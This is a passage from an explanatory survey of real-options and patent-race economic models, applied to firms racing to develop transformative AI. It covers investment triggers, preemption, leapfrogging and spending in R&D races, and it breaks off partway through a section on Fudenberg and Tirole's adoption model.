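# Real options and strategic investment models of races to develop transformative technologies

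## What it means to treat an investment as an option

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an irreversible investment when the holder chooses. The name comes from finance, where a call option lets its owner buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. The owner buys only if the share is worth more than that price. A company that could build a factory or start a research programme is in a similar position, because it can invest now, later or never, and the value of what it would get keeps changing. Economists have used this analogy since the early 1980s to work out when a single firm should invest. They have since extended it to rivals who can take the same opportunity and, in 2025 and 2026, to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at most kinds of mental work.

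### Why a positive net present value is not enough

The net present value (NPV) of a project is its expected future receipts, discounted to today, minus the cost of investing. Business students learn to invest whenever NPV is positive. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues that this rule is wrong for most large investments because it assumes either that the firm can recover its money or that it cannot invest later, and usually neither is true.

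Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, set out three conditions that together produce the error: the project's cash flows are uncertain, the firm cannot recover all of its outlay, and it has some freedom over when to invest. They credit Arrow and Fisher, and Henry, with pioneering this line of work.

Irreversibility is more common than it sounds. A steel plant can only make steel, as Pindyck points out, so when demand for steel falls, the plant loses value and the companies that might buy it face the same weak demand as the seller. Advertising has no resale value. Even office computers, which almost any business could use, resell for well below their purchase price. Research is close to fully irreversible, since a failed programme leaves little that anyone would buy.

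If any one of the three conditions fails, the NPV rule is more or less correct. A firm that could sell the project for what it paid could invest now and reverse the decision later. A firm that had to invest now or never would gain nothing by waiting, so it should invest if the NPV was positive. A firm that knew the future would learn nothing by waiting, although it might still delay in order to pay later or to let the market grow. When all three conditions hold, a firm that invests gives up the chance to wait for new information and then decline. Pindyck counts the value of that lost option as a cost of investing, so the project's value must exceed its purchase cost by at least that amount.

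### An example with two dates

Suppose a project costs 100, whether the firm invests this year or next. Next year it will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal probability, and it earns nothing before then. The firm cares only about expected value and discounts at 10 per cent a year.

If the firm invests now, it pays 100 for something with an expected value of 120 next year. That is worth 120/1.1 = 109.09 today, so the NPV is 9.09. By the textbook rule, the firm should invest.

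If the firm waits, it will invest next year only if the project is worth 180, for a gain of 80. Otherwise it neither gains nor loses. The value of waiting is therefore 0.5 × 80/1.1 = 36.36, four times the value of investing now.

The difference, 27.27, has two parts. If the firm committed today to buying next year, whatever happened, its position would be worth (120 − 100)/1.1 = 18.18. That is 9.09 more than investing now is worth, all of it interest saved by paying later. The remaining 18.18 of the difference comes from being able to refuse, which spares the firm a loss of 40 half the time.

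Greater uncertainty increases this second part. If the two outcomes were 220 and 20 instead, the expected value would still be 120 and the NPV of investing now would still be 9.09, so a firm that looked only at NPV would see no difference between the two projects. But waiting would now be worth 0.5 × 120/1.1 = 54.55, because the firm could collect the larger gain and still avoid the larger loss by not investing.

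Waiting is not always better, and the firm should invest now if doing so would also bring in income this year worth more than 27.27. Pindyck's example includes income of this kind. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today and, from next year, for either $150 or $50 with equal chance. At 10 per cent interest, building now is worth $300 and waiting is worth $386. The two would be equal if the factory cost $642. At any lower cost the firm should build at once, because the first-year revenue it would lose by waiting is worth more than the chance to back out.

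When a firm can choose among many dates instead of two, the comparison becomes a search for a trigger, the project value at which it becomes best to invest. McDonald and Siegel derived an explicit formula for the value of the option in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), and their simulations showed that this value can be large for ordinary numbers. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) shows that the theory can explain two habits that had puzzled economists. Firms wait to invest until prices are well above long-run average cost, and they keep loss-making operations open for long periods. Other factors could also explain part of this behavior, since a firm that is short of credit will also be slow to invest.

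### When someone else can take the opportunity

The example assumed that the project would still be available next year. A patent or an oil lease nearly guarantees this, because the law excludes others until the right expires. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) treats such cases as exceptions. Most firms have no such legal protection for their opportunities, and a competitor who acts on a related opportunity can reduce the value of theirs. Research is usually exposed to competition in this way, because a patent protects an invention only after someone has made it, and until then several laboratories may be pursuing the same patent.

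Suppose a rival will take the project during the year with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth (1 − *p*) × 36.36, which falls to 9.09 when *p* is 0.75. A firm should invest now if it thinks *p* is above 0.75 and wait if it thinks *p* is lower. Weeds describes the extreme case, in which two identical firms compete and the first to invest takes everything. Delay then has no value, so each firm invests as soon as the payoff is barely positive, and the NPV rule applies again. This is called preemption, which means investing earlier than one would like to stop a rival from getting there first. Rivalry does not always lead to preemption, since Weeds's own model also has outcomes in which both firms hold back.

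*p* depends on what the rival decides, and the rival is making the same calculation about the first firm. Economists deal with this circularity by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each firm, such that no firm could do better by changing only its own plan.

Suppose two identical firms must choose at the same moment between investing now and waiting. If both want the project at the same date, a coin toss decides who gets it, and the loser pays nothing. If both wait, each firm's position is worth half of 36.36, or 18.18. A firm that invested now instead would get only 9.09, so waiting together is a Nash equilibrium. If both invest now, each position is worth half of 9.09, or about 4.55. A firm that waited instead would get nothing, so investing together is also a Nash equilibrium. Both firms would be better off waiting together, but if both are investing now,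 neither can reach that outcome by acting alone.

A Nash equilibrium can also depend on a bluff. Suppose one firm announces that if its rival invests first, it will build a copy at a loss and start a price war. If the rival believes this and holds back, neither firm has a reason to change its plan, and the first firm never has to carry out its threat. But if the rival did invest, the first firm would only lose money by carrying it out. According to Econlib, an online economics library, the game theorist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test in 1965. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each firm's plan must be its best one from every point the game could reach, including points nobody expects it to reach. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* credits Selten with using this test to exclude "empty threats and promises."

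In a dangerous race, promises matter as much as threats. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses subgame perfection to study firms whose research could end in disaster. A firm considering stopping needs to know whether its rival would see this and stop too. It can rely on that response only if stopping would then be in the rival's own interest. Weeds uses a further refinement, Markov perfect equilibrium, in which a firm's plan depends only on the current state (the value of the prize and who has already invested), not on how the firms got there.

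### What sets a transformative technology apart

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change the whole economy or the balance of power. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model it as a technology that every sector of the economy can adopt and that makes output grow faster, whereas an ordinary improvement would raise output once. It also brings a new risk of disaster, and the damage would be greater the more capable the technology has become. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal count AI as transformative if it raises productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports.

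An investor in a transformative technology competes for a far larger prize than the owner of a widget factory, so arriving late means losing more, and the winner's lead may last. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes strong assumptions about both. In his model, AGI would replace human mental labour at no marginal cost, and the first to have it would pull so far ahead in research and military power that the second would be left with a payoff close to zero. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm that is behind still earns profits, though they shrink as its rival advances. Much of the disagreement about how hard rivals will race stems from different assumptions about how much the loser keeps.

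Nobody knows in advance whether the technology will work. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, urge economists to prepare for AI at or above human level while acknowledging "significant uncertainty about both the timeline and feasibility" of such advances. This uncertainty differs from uncertainty about a price. The price of widgets will become known next year whether or not the firm builds its factory, but a firm that puts off research may learn nothing about whether the technology works unless somebody else does the research.

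The remaining difference is that the investment can harm outsiders. The widget maker who misjudges the market loses his own $800, but the firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model may bear only part of the damage that a disaster would do to society. If so, they adopt the new technology too fast. Use of the technology, like the money spent on it, may also be impossible to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even once they are known to harm learning. Gradual adoption gives society time to find out whether the danger is real, but most of the value of that delay goes to people other than the firm that decides when to launch.

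### The families of model

Five families of models each capture some of these features. In single-firm option models, such as McDonald and Siegel's, one investor chooses the best time to commit to a project that nobody else can take. In patent-race models, which economists developed around 1980, the prize does not fluctuate, and rivals choose how much to spend on being the first to make a discovery. Option games combine the two, so the value of the prize moves at random and each firm's investment changes the value of the other firms' options. In safety-speed contests, such as the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between arriving first and avoiding catastrophe. In stopping games with disaster risk, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, firms are already advancing and each decides when to stop, while every step by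 the leader increases the danger for all.

These families of models overlap. Weeds's model is an option game with a patent race, and Tan's is an option game in which one developer's failure ruins both. The families also differ in whether a firm decides when to begin, how much to spend, how careful to be, or when to stop. A result about one of these decisions may not hold for another. For example, a model that predicts firms will delay starting research may be no help in predicting whether they will rush to release the product.

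How useful such models are for thinking about transformative technologies depends on the answers to three questions. How do they represent a race, and under what conditions do they predict haste or delay? How do they treat a firm's choice of which technology to commercialise (sell or license, rather than only develop or use in-house)? And can they include limits on what is technically possible and morally acceptable, or must those limits come from outside the model?

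## How long a lone developer should wait

A firm that can invest at any time, rather than on one of two dates, needs a rule for when to stop waiting. McDonald and Siegel found one for a single investor whose opportunity never expires. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, adapted it to a firm trying to build AGI and concluded that the effort may be too slow and too expensive for most private firms. Both models start by assuming how a project's value changes over time.

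### How the project's value moves

Let V be the value today of everything the firm would receive if it invested now, and let I be the cost of investing. The firm knows what V is today but not what it will be next month. McDonald and Siegel assume that V follows geometric Brownian motion. In each short interval, V changes by some percentage. Part of that percentage is steady (the drift), and the rest is random and follows a bell curve. Past changes give no clue to the next one. Because the changes are percentages, a project worth $10 billion moves by ten times as many dollars as one worth $1 billion, and V never falls below zero. In symbols,

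dV = αV dt + σV dz

where α is the drift per year, σ is the volatility, and dz is a random draw with mean zero and variance dt.

If V has no drift and an annual volatility of 20 per cent, it has about a two-in-three chance of ending the year between 80 and 120 per cent of its starting value. Uncertainty grows with the square root of time, so after four years the equivalent range is about 62 to 138 per cent. McDonald and Siegel give 20 per cent as the annual volatility of the stock market, and Pindyck considers it a conservative figure for many projects.

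### Deriving the trigger

Let F(V) be the value of the option to invest. An unused option pays no income, so its owner gains only if F rises. An owner who cares only about expected value will hold the option as long as F is expected to rise at the interest rate, r. Itô's lemma, the rule for how a function of a randomly moving quantity changes, turns this into a differential equation:

½σ²V²F″ + αVF′ = rF

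The left side is the expected gain per year from waiting. Its first term comes from volatility. Because F curves upwards, a rise in V adds more to the option's value than an equal fall takes away. The second term comes from the drift in V. The right side is the interest the owner could have earned per year on a sum equal to the option's value.

A function of the form F = AV^β solves the equation if

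½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = r

Two values of β satisfy this, one negative and one positive. The negative one would make the option enormously valuable as V approached zero, when an option on a worthless project should be worth nothing, so only the positive one is of use. It is greater than 1 as long as the drift is below the interest rate. (If V grew faster than that, the firm would always do better to wait.)

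That leaves two unknowns, the constant A and the trigger V*. Two conditions at the trigger determine them.

The first is value matching, F(V*) = V* − I. When the firm invests, it gives up the option, pays I and receives a project worth V*, so the option must be worth V* − I at that moment.

The second condition is smooth pasting, F′(V*) = 1. An extra dollar of V adds a dollar to the payoff from investing, and at the trigger it must also add a dollar to the value of the option. If it added more to the option's value, the option would be worth less than V − I just below the trigger, and the firm should already have invested. If it added less, a firm that waited briefly at the trigger would gain more from a small rise in V than it would lose from a small fall, so it should not invest yet.

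Putting F = AV^β into the two conditions gives β(V* − I) = V*, and therefore

V* = β/(β − 1) × I

McDonald and Siegel derive the same formula in a way that makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose the firm invests when V first reaches a trigger C. Its profit will be C − I, and the expected discount factor on that profit is (V/C)^β. A higher trigger brings a larger profit, but later, and perhaps never. The best trigger maximizes (C − I)(V/C)^β.

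Suppose the interest rate is 4 per cent, the drift is zero and σ is 20 per cent. Then ½ × 0.04 × β(β − 1) = 0.04, so β is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the project costs 100 and is worth 100 today, its NPV is zero, but the option to invest at a trigger of 200 is worth 25. The option would be worth only 22.2 with a trigger of 150, because the firm would invest too early, or with a trigger of 300, because it would wait too long.

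The trigger is exactly twice the cost when the drift is zero and the variance, σ², equals the interest rate. McDonald and Siegel's 1986 version of *The Value of Waiting to Invest* allows for investors who dislike risk and still finds that, for reasonable parameter values, it can be best to wait until benefits are twice the costs.

### What moves the trigger

If volatility is 50 per cent instead of 20, β falls to about 1.255 and the trigger rises to 4.9 times the cost. A firm whose project costs $10 billion should then wait to invest until the project is worth $49 billion.

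As in the two-date example, the firm can profit from large rises and refuse to invest after large falls. Greater volatility makes large rises more likely, so waiting for one reduces the present value of the eventual profit by less. Doubling the trigger cuts the present value of each dollar of eventual profit to a quarter when β is 2, but only to about 42 per cent when β is 1.255.

A developer who waits may never invest. McDonald and Siegel point out that if the drift is less than half the variance, V may never reach the trigger, V*. With zero drift, the chance that V ever reaches it is V/V*. A project worth exactly its cost today has a one-in-two chance of going ahead when σ is 20 per cent, and about a one-in-five chance when σ is 50 per cent.

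A firm has less reason to wait if it expects the project's value, V, to fall, but waiting can still be right. McDonald and Siegel calculate that even if the firm expects V to shrink by a quarter over the next year, it may do best to wait until V is as much as 20 per cent above the cost.

Higher interest rates can raise or lower the trigger, depending on what is held fixed. McDonald and Siegel keep the drift fixed, so a higher rate makes future profits worth less and waiting less attractive. At 6 per cent, their trigger falls from 2 to 1.77 times the cost. Pindyck instead fixes the income the firm gives up by not owning the project, at 4 per cent of V a year. The project's value must then grow faster when interest rates rise, and the trigger rises to 2.37.

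### Breakthroughs and backlashes

Geometric Brownian motion has no sudden leaps, but Gries and Naudé argue that AI research has had many. The Lighthill report of 1973 found that AI had not delivered the major impact its researchers had promised, and investment collapsed. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, revived the field in the 1980s, but their cost and poor returns then helped bankrupt hundreds of AI companies. Advances in deep learning started another boom in 2006.

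In Gries and Naudé's model, profits therefore change only by jumps, which arrive at random with a fixed hazard rate and vary in size (a compound Poisson process). The model uses one such process before launch and another after it. Before launch, the jumps change the profit that the firm would earn if it released its current system. A research breakthrough raises this potential profit, and a technical dead end or a new law lowers it. After launch, the jumps change the firm's actual profit, as customers find new uses for the system, the public turns against it or a recession begins.

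At each moment the firm can launch what it has, continue the research or give up. Launching exposes it to the second set of jumps, while continuing lets it hold back if the news is bad. As in the familiar solution, the firm launches when the expected value of its future profits reaches β/(β − 1) times the cost, but here β depends on the jumps before launch. The cost is everything the firm has spent on research so far, with interest. At 4 per cent interest, a programme costing $10 billion a year has a total cost of about $123 billion after ten years and $306 billion after twenty.

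Gries and Naudé also derive the expected time to launch. For a given profit threshold, and with profits that move only by jumps, it comes to

expected time = (distance to the threshold + average size of a breakthrough) ÷ average progress per year

with profits measured in logarithms, so that equal distances are equal percentage changes. The average breakthrough appears because the jump that finally crosses the threshold usually overshoots it.

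The expected wait depends heavily on the mix of good and bad news. Suppose potential profit must grow tenfold before the firm launches, which is a rise of 2.3 in its natural logarithm. Jumps arrive every two years on average, with breakthroughs adding an average of 0.5 to the logarithm and backlashes subtracting an average of 0.25. If 60 per cent of jumps are breakthroughs, the expected wait is 28 years. If 40 per cent are, it is 112 years. If only a third are, average progress is zero and the expected wait is infinite.

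Gries and Naudé also ask how the launch date changes when jumps become larger or more frequent. They call the effect ambiguous in general and give conditions for an earlier launch, but one of these conditions cannot hold, because it implies that the firm would on average reach a high threshold sooner than a low one. The mistake comes from a sign error in the derivative of the expected time, which has a minus where there should be a plus.

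With the sign corrected, Gries and Naudé's verbal argument about events after launch still holds. If good surprises outweigh bad ones, a launch is worth more, so the threshold is lower and the firm launches earlier, even with an imperfect and perhaps unsafe prototype. They suggest that governments could use the same mechanism to delay a launch, by threatening the profits that follow it until the product is good enough. The effect of events during the research remains ambiguous. More frequent jumps speed up progress if breakthroughs dominate, but they also add uncertainty, which can raise the threshold.

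A deeper problem is that the formula counts money already spent on research, which is gone whether the firm launches or not and so should not affect the decision. A firm that has spent $123 billion cannot get any of it back by delaying. The cost that should matter is next year's research budget, which the firm could still save by launching or quitting, but it is missing from the equation for the option's value. As a result, the model makes the firm hold out for more the longer it has been working, and the solution has no trigger for giving up, even though that is one of the three choices.

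Gries and Naudé also impose smooth pasting, which is hard to justify in their model. The argument for that condition relies on a fixed cost, I, and small movements of V around the trigger. Here I grows every year and profits change only in jumps, so the true threshold could differ from the one they give.

### Whether private firms can afford to try

Gries and Naudé (2022) expected that if anyone invented AGI, it would probably be a government or a very large company such as Google or Alibaba. Their paper does not estimate how often breakthroughs happen or what the research costs, so its conclusion about private firms rests more on their judgement of those numbers than on the mathematics. *Investing in Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, Gries and Dimitri, 2024) returned to the question of how much firms must invest, and for how long.

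Private investment in AI companies reached $344.7 billion in 2025, more than double the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and they expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

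The prediction that only a few could afford to compete has been fairly accurate. Stanford HAI found that only 28 of 5,505 private AI investments in 2025 exceeded $1 billion. The expectation that governments might lead has been less accurate, at least in the United States, where Stanford HAI reports that public contracts and grants for AI totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025. China is harder to judge, because state-backed funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

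OpenAI fits neither of Gries and Naudé's categories. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports that the company spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, and took in $13 billion. It covered the gap with outside funding, including a $122 billion round in 2026. The firm in the model has no outside investors and earns nothing until it launches AGI. OpenAI sells less capable systems in the meantime, which brings in revenue and helps investors judge the company.

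Only some of these sums are bets on AGI, because much of the capital spending pays for data centres that serve today's customers. Microsoft's chief financial officer says that demand still exceeds supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Heavy spending also does not prove that the investment will be profitable. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for new equipment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

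### How far to trust the trigger

Pindyck can use the riskless interest rate without assuming anything about the firm's attitude to risk. He imagines an investor who owns the option and bets against an asset whose price moves exactly in line with V. Gains on one cancel losses on the other, so the combination carries no risk and must earn the riskless rate. The method is reasonable for a copper mine, because copper is traded, but Pindyck warns that it may fail for a new product unrelated to any existing one. AGI is a clear example. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), but their shares would be a poor substitute for such an asset because their prices will also depend on advertising and sales to businesses.

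Gries and Naudé avoid the problem by assuming that the firm is indifferent to risk. Pindyck notes that without that assumption or a matching asset, no theory determines the discount rate unless one makes restrictive assumptions about investors' or managers' preferences. In the example with 20 per cent volatility and no drift, raising the discount rate from 4 to 12 per cent lowers the trigger from 2 to 1.5 times the cost, so the firm should still wait for more than a positive NPV, but the margin it needs is much smaller.

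Nobody knows the probability distribution of V for AGI either. Economists often choose geometric Brownian motion because it gives a simple formula, and for ordinary commodities this may do little harm. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory with the decisions of Canadian copper mines to add capacity and finds that it explains the timing and size of their investments well. Simulations with a mean-reverting copper price suggest that the results do not depend crucially on geometric Brownian motion. But AGI, unlike copper, has no price history from which to estimate the volatility σ. Since moving σ from 20 to 50 per cent more than doubles the trigger, the formula is better evidence that a lone firm should wait than of how long it should wait.

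Finally, the firm in these models has no rival whose decisions respond to its own. Gries and Naudé mention a competing AGI only as one possible cause of lower profits. McDonald and Siegel allow for the chance that the opportunity suddenly becomes worthless, for instance because another innovator brings out something better, and show that the firm should add the hazard rate of this event to its discount rate. A hazard rate of 10 per cent a year lowers the trigger in their main example from 2 to 1.46 times the cost. That calculation treats the hazard rate as fixed, whereas a real competitor may speed up when it sees the firm getting close. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, uses this kind of rivalry to explain why the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI even though the standard theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme.

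## Races in which spending buys speed

In patent-race models, a rival can raise its hazard rate by spending more. All firms start at the same time and choose only how much to spend.

### One payment, then luck

*Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race between several identical firms. Each firm pays a sum x at the start and then makes the discovery at a constant hazard rate h(x) that increases with x. The first to succeed gets a prize V, and the others get nothing. V is fixed and known, unlike in the lone investor's case, where it changes over time. The firms' discovery times are independent.

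A firm with a hazard rate of 0.2 has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding within a year and will wait five years on average. Its past doesn't affect its chances, so after four years of failure it still has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding in the fifth.

Let a be the sum of the rivals' hazard rates. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−(a+h)t). In the next short interval dt, the firm wins with probability h dt, and the prize is worth e^(−rt)V in today's money. Adding this up over all future dates and subtracting the payment gives

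expected profit = hV/(r + a + h) − x

The firm treats a as given and spends until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

h′(x)(r + a)V/(r + a + h)² = 1

Part of the return on that last dollar comes at the expense of the rivals, who are now less likely to win. With two firms, the spender's gain is proportional to r + h and the rival's loss to h, where r is the interest rate and h is each firm's hazard rate. If r is 10 per cent and h is 0.2, two-thirds of the gain is taken from the rival. The spender counts the whole gain, but only the remaining third, which comes from getting the prize sooner, is a gain to the two firms together.

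Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion and a hazard rate of h costs a firm $300h² billion, so doubling the hazard rate quadruples the cost. In equilibrium, each of two firms chooses a hazard rate of 0.2, spends $12 billion and expects a profit of $28 billion. If the firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, each would spend $5 billion and expect a profit of $31 billion. The first discovery would then take 3.9 years on average instead of 2.5.

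This is overspending by the standard of the firms' own profits, but it can still be too little for society, because the public may want the discovery sooner than the firms do. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski 2008) cites case studies of 17 industrial innovations in which the median return was 56 per cent to society and 25 per cent to the innovator.

Loury also found that too many firms enter. In the example, a third firm joins because it expects a profit of $18 billion, but its entry lowers the firms' combined profit from $56 billion to $54 billion. Some duplication is worthwhile, as *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* points out, because a second laboratory raises the chance of success. But an entrant compares its costs with its own expected prize, much of which it takes from firms already in the race.

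### Whether more rivals make each firm spend more

When the third firm joins, each firm's spending drops from $12 billion to $10 billion. Loury showed that whenever at least two firms are racing, each new rival makes the others spend less, but the first discovery still comes sooner because more firms are trying.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed one assumption and got the opposite result. Their firms pay x every year until somebody succeeds. Leaving aside any fixed entry cost, expected profit becomes

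(hV − x)/(r + a + h)

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, puts the condition for the best speed in a form that is easy to interpret. If c(h) is the yearly cost of a hazard rate h, and W is the expected value of still being in the race, then

c′(h) = V − W

A firm that wins gains the prize but gives up the value of still being in the race. More rivals reduce that value, so each firm gains more on balance from winning and speeds up.

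The two models differ because firms pay at different times. In Loury's model, a firm pays upfront, so a faster rival only makes it more likely that the payment was wasted. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm pays as the race goes on and stops when a rival wins, so an extra $1 billion a year is a smaller commitment if the race will probably be short.

Doraszelski gives a numerical example with costs of this second kind and an interest rate of 5 per cent. Scaled up to a prize of $100 billion, the example has two firms each spending $6.0 billion a year, although their joint profit would be highest if each spent $1.6 billion. Under the same assumptions, a lone firm would spend $2.6 billion a year, and three firms would spend $7.7 billion each.

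But adding a third firm also shortens the race from three years to about 21 months on average, and cuts each firm's total spending from about $18 billion to about $14 billion. Vickers credits Jennifer Reinganum, another early patent-race theorist, with observing that total spending can fall while the yearly rate rises. The two models therefore conflict less than they seem to, since Loury's x is a total and Lee and Wilde's is a rate.

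An AI developer has both kinds of cost, because it commits to data centres in advance and pays researchers as it goes. Vickers modelled both together and found that adding rivals could raise or lower spending on each. According to Lee and Wilde, Loury's other two conclusions, that firms overspend and that too many enter, hold for either kind of cost.

### When a small lead ends the race

Since past work makes no difference in either model, no firm can be ahead. Vickers concluded that such models are "not really models of races at all."

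*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience. Two firms work at the same fixed speed, but one started slightly earlier. A firm working alone would expect to profit, but if both firms stayed until the discovery, each would expect to lose money.

After enough research, a firm's chance of success is high enough that it would carry on even if its rival did too. The leader reaches that point first. The follower, still slightly short of it, would lose money by continuing against a rival that will not leave, so it would have to drop out. Because it foresees this, it never starts. A head start of one day is enough to keep the follower out, even though its chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as the leader's. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption,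 after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar result in a model with no element of chance. Their firms take turns to pay for progress towards a finishing line. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and moving a distance d in one turn costs d². The leader is 9 from the finish and the laggard is 11 away. The laggard would have to pay 121 to finish in one turn, more than the prize is worth. If it moved only part of the way, the leader would respond by finishing at once for 81. So the laggard spends nothing, and the leader can save money by taking two turns, at a total cost of 40.5.

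The leader saves that money only because its threat to spend it on going faster is credible. A firm that values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently can make its rival give up even when it is farther from the finish.

### How a follower can get back in front

A follower has more reason to continue if it can overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues found two ways this can happen.

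A less experienced firm can overtake its rival if the research has stages. When a firm must make a preliminary discovery before it can work on the final product, the less experienced firm may get lucky and make that discovery first. Its rival then becomes the follower and may be the one to drop out.

The other is a delay in seeing what the rival has done. In their example, each firm can take no steps, one step or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out. A firm one step behind sometimes sprints, hoping that the leader has chosen to save money, and the leader sometimes sprints to guard against this. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the follower always drops out.

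AI developers can hide progress by using a model internally before they release it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this delay and finds that a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy can therefore help a follower catch up or help a leader extend its lead.

Vickers solved a two-stage race in which a hazard rate of h costs ½h² a year, the prize is worth 1 and there is no discounting. At every point, a firm's best hazard rate equals the gain in expected profit from completing its current stage.

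Suppose both firms have one stage left. Each wins half the time. The race lasts 1/(2h) years on average, so each firm expects to spend h/4, and its position is worth W = ½ − h/4. Its best hazard rate is h = 1 − W. Solving the two equations gives h = ⅔ and W = ⅓. The firms together expect to spend a third of the prize on trying to win it. Working backwards from there gives the other positions:

| Stages left: firm, rival | Value of the firm's position | Firm's hazard rate |
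|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2, 1 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 2, 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

A leader with one stage left already has a position worth 0.62, so finishing adds only 0.38. The follower gains even less by completing its stage, because that only brings it into an expensive tie worth 0.33 to each firm. If it catches up, both firms speed up sharply, since each now has 0.67 to gain from the next success. The follower wins about one race in five.

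A firm's pace can depend more on how close its rival is than on how close the firm is to finishing. In Vickers's three-stage version, a firm with two stages left and a rival one stage behind works at a rate of 0.31. If it completes another stage before the rival does, it leads by two stages and slows to 0.17, even though it has only one stage left.

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) added discounting and a fixed cost of staying in the race. The leader still works harder than the follower, and both speed up if the follower draws level. The fixed cost can make the follower quit, especially when the prize is small. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) also found that the leader makes more effort and that effort rises as the gap narrows. People behaved similarly in a laboratory race in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025),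 with average effort highest among tied players.

### Does the winner take everything?

Winner-takes-all is the wrong description of competition between successive AI models. In 2026 several companies release frontier models of similar strength within months of one another, and customers pay more than one of them, so a developer that comes second with a given capability still earns some revenue.

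Whether firms spend too much or too little depends on what the runner-up gets. Doraszelski shows that firms spend more than would maximize their joint profit when losing is worth less than still being in the race. When losing is worth more, each firm gains from a rival's success and spends too little, hoping that the other will do the work. In his example with free copying, both firms receive the full $100 billion whoever succeeds. Each spends $1.1 billion a year, although $3.6 billion would be best for the pair.

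With his figures, the switch comes when the loser gets about 52 per cent of what the winner gets. So a market with several profitable developers could still have too much spending if coming second pays much less than coming first. To settle this, one would need to know how much profit a developer loses by releasing a given capability a few months late, not just how similar the models are.

The survival of several developers also counts against the prediction that a tiny lead drives everyone else out, but followers may stay either because they can overtake the leader or because second place is profitable. In the latter case, the race does not meet Fudenberg and colleagues' condition that two firms cannot both expect a profit.

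This doesn't rule out a final race for a different prize, the decisive lead that would come only with AGI. A firm that shared Tan's assumption about the loser's payoff might spend heavily on AGI even if it was comfortably profitable in second place today. Sales of current models are weak evidence about that assumption, because those models don't give the winner a decisive lead.

### A prize that never changes

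Firms in these models have no reason to wait. If a firm's expected profit in Loury's model is positive today, starting next year delays that profit and gives rivals a year's head start. If the expected profit is negative, waiting will not help, because the prize will be no larger next year. Weeds points out that the patent-race models rule out any option value of delay because they fix the return to a successful discovery.

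That is a serious omission for a technology whose commercial value is as uncertain as AGI's, and it means the models cannot explain why a race begins when it does. They also leave out carelessness. A firm can go faster only by spending more, whereas in the safety-speed contests it can also take fewer precautions. Weeds addresses timing by keeping Loury's single payment and constant hazard rate but letting the value of the patent change at random, so each firm must decide when to start the race.

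## Two firms holding the same option to invest

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) worked out when two rivals will invest if they know the future exactly. Weeds built on their model and found that two rivals may wait longer than a firm with no rival.

### Adopting a technology that gets cheaper

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, two firms can each adopt a new technology once. Adoption gets cheaper over time, so both would like to wait, but the first to adopt earns more until the other follows. At every date, each firm therefore compares its payoff from adopting now, knowing that its rival will then choose its own best date, with its payoff if the rival adopted now and it followed later.

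Steg (2016), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, gives a numerical example of this game, which is scaled up here. Adoption costs $100 million today, and this cost falls by about 8 per cent a year. The interest rate is 2 per cent. A firm earns nothing before it adopts, $3 million a year as the only adopter, and $1.2 million a year once both have adopted.

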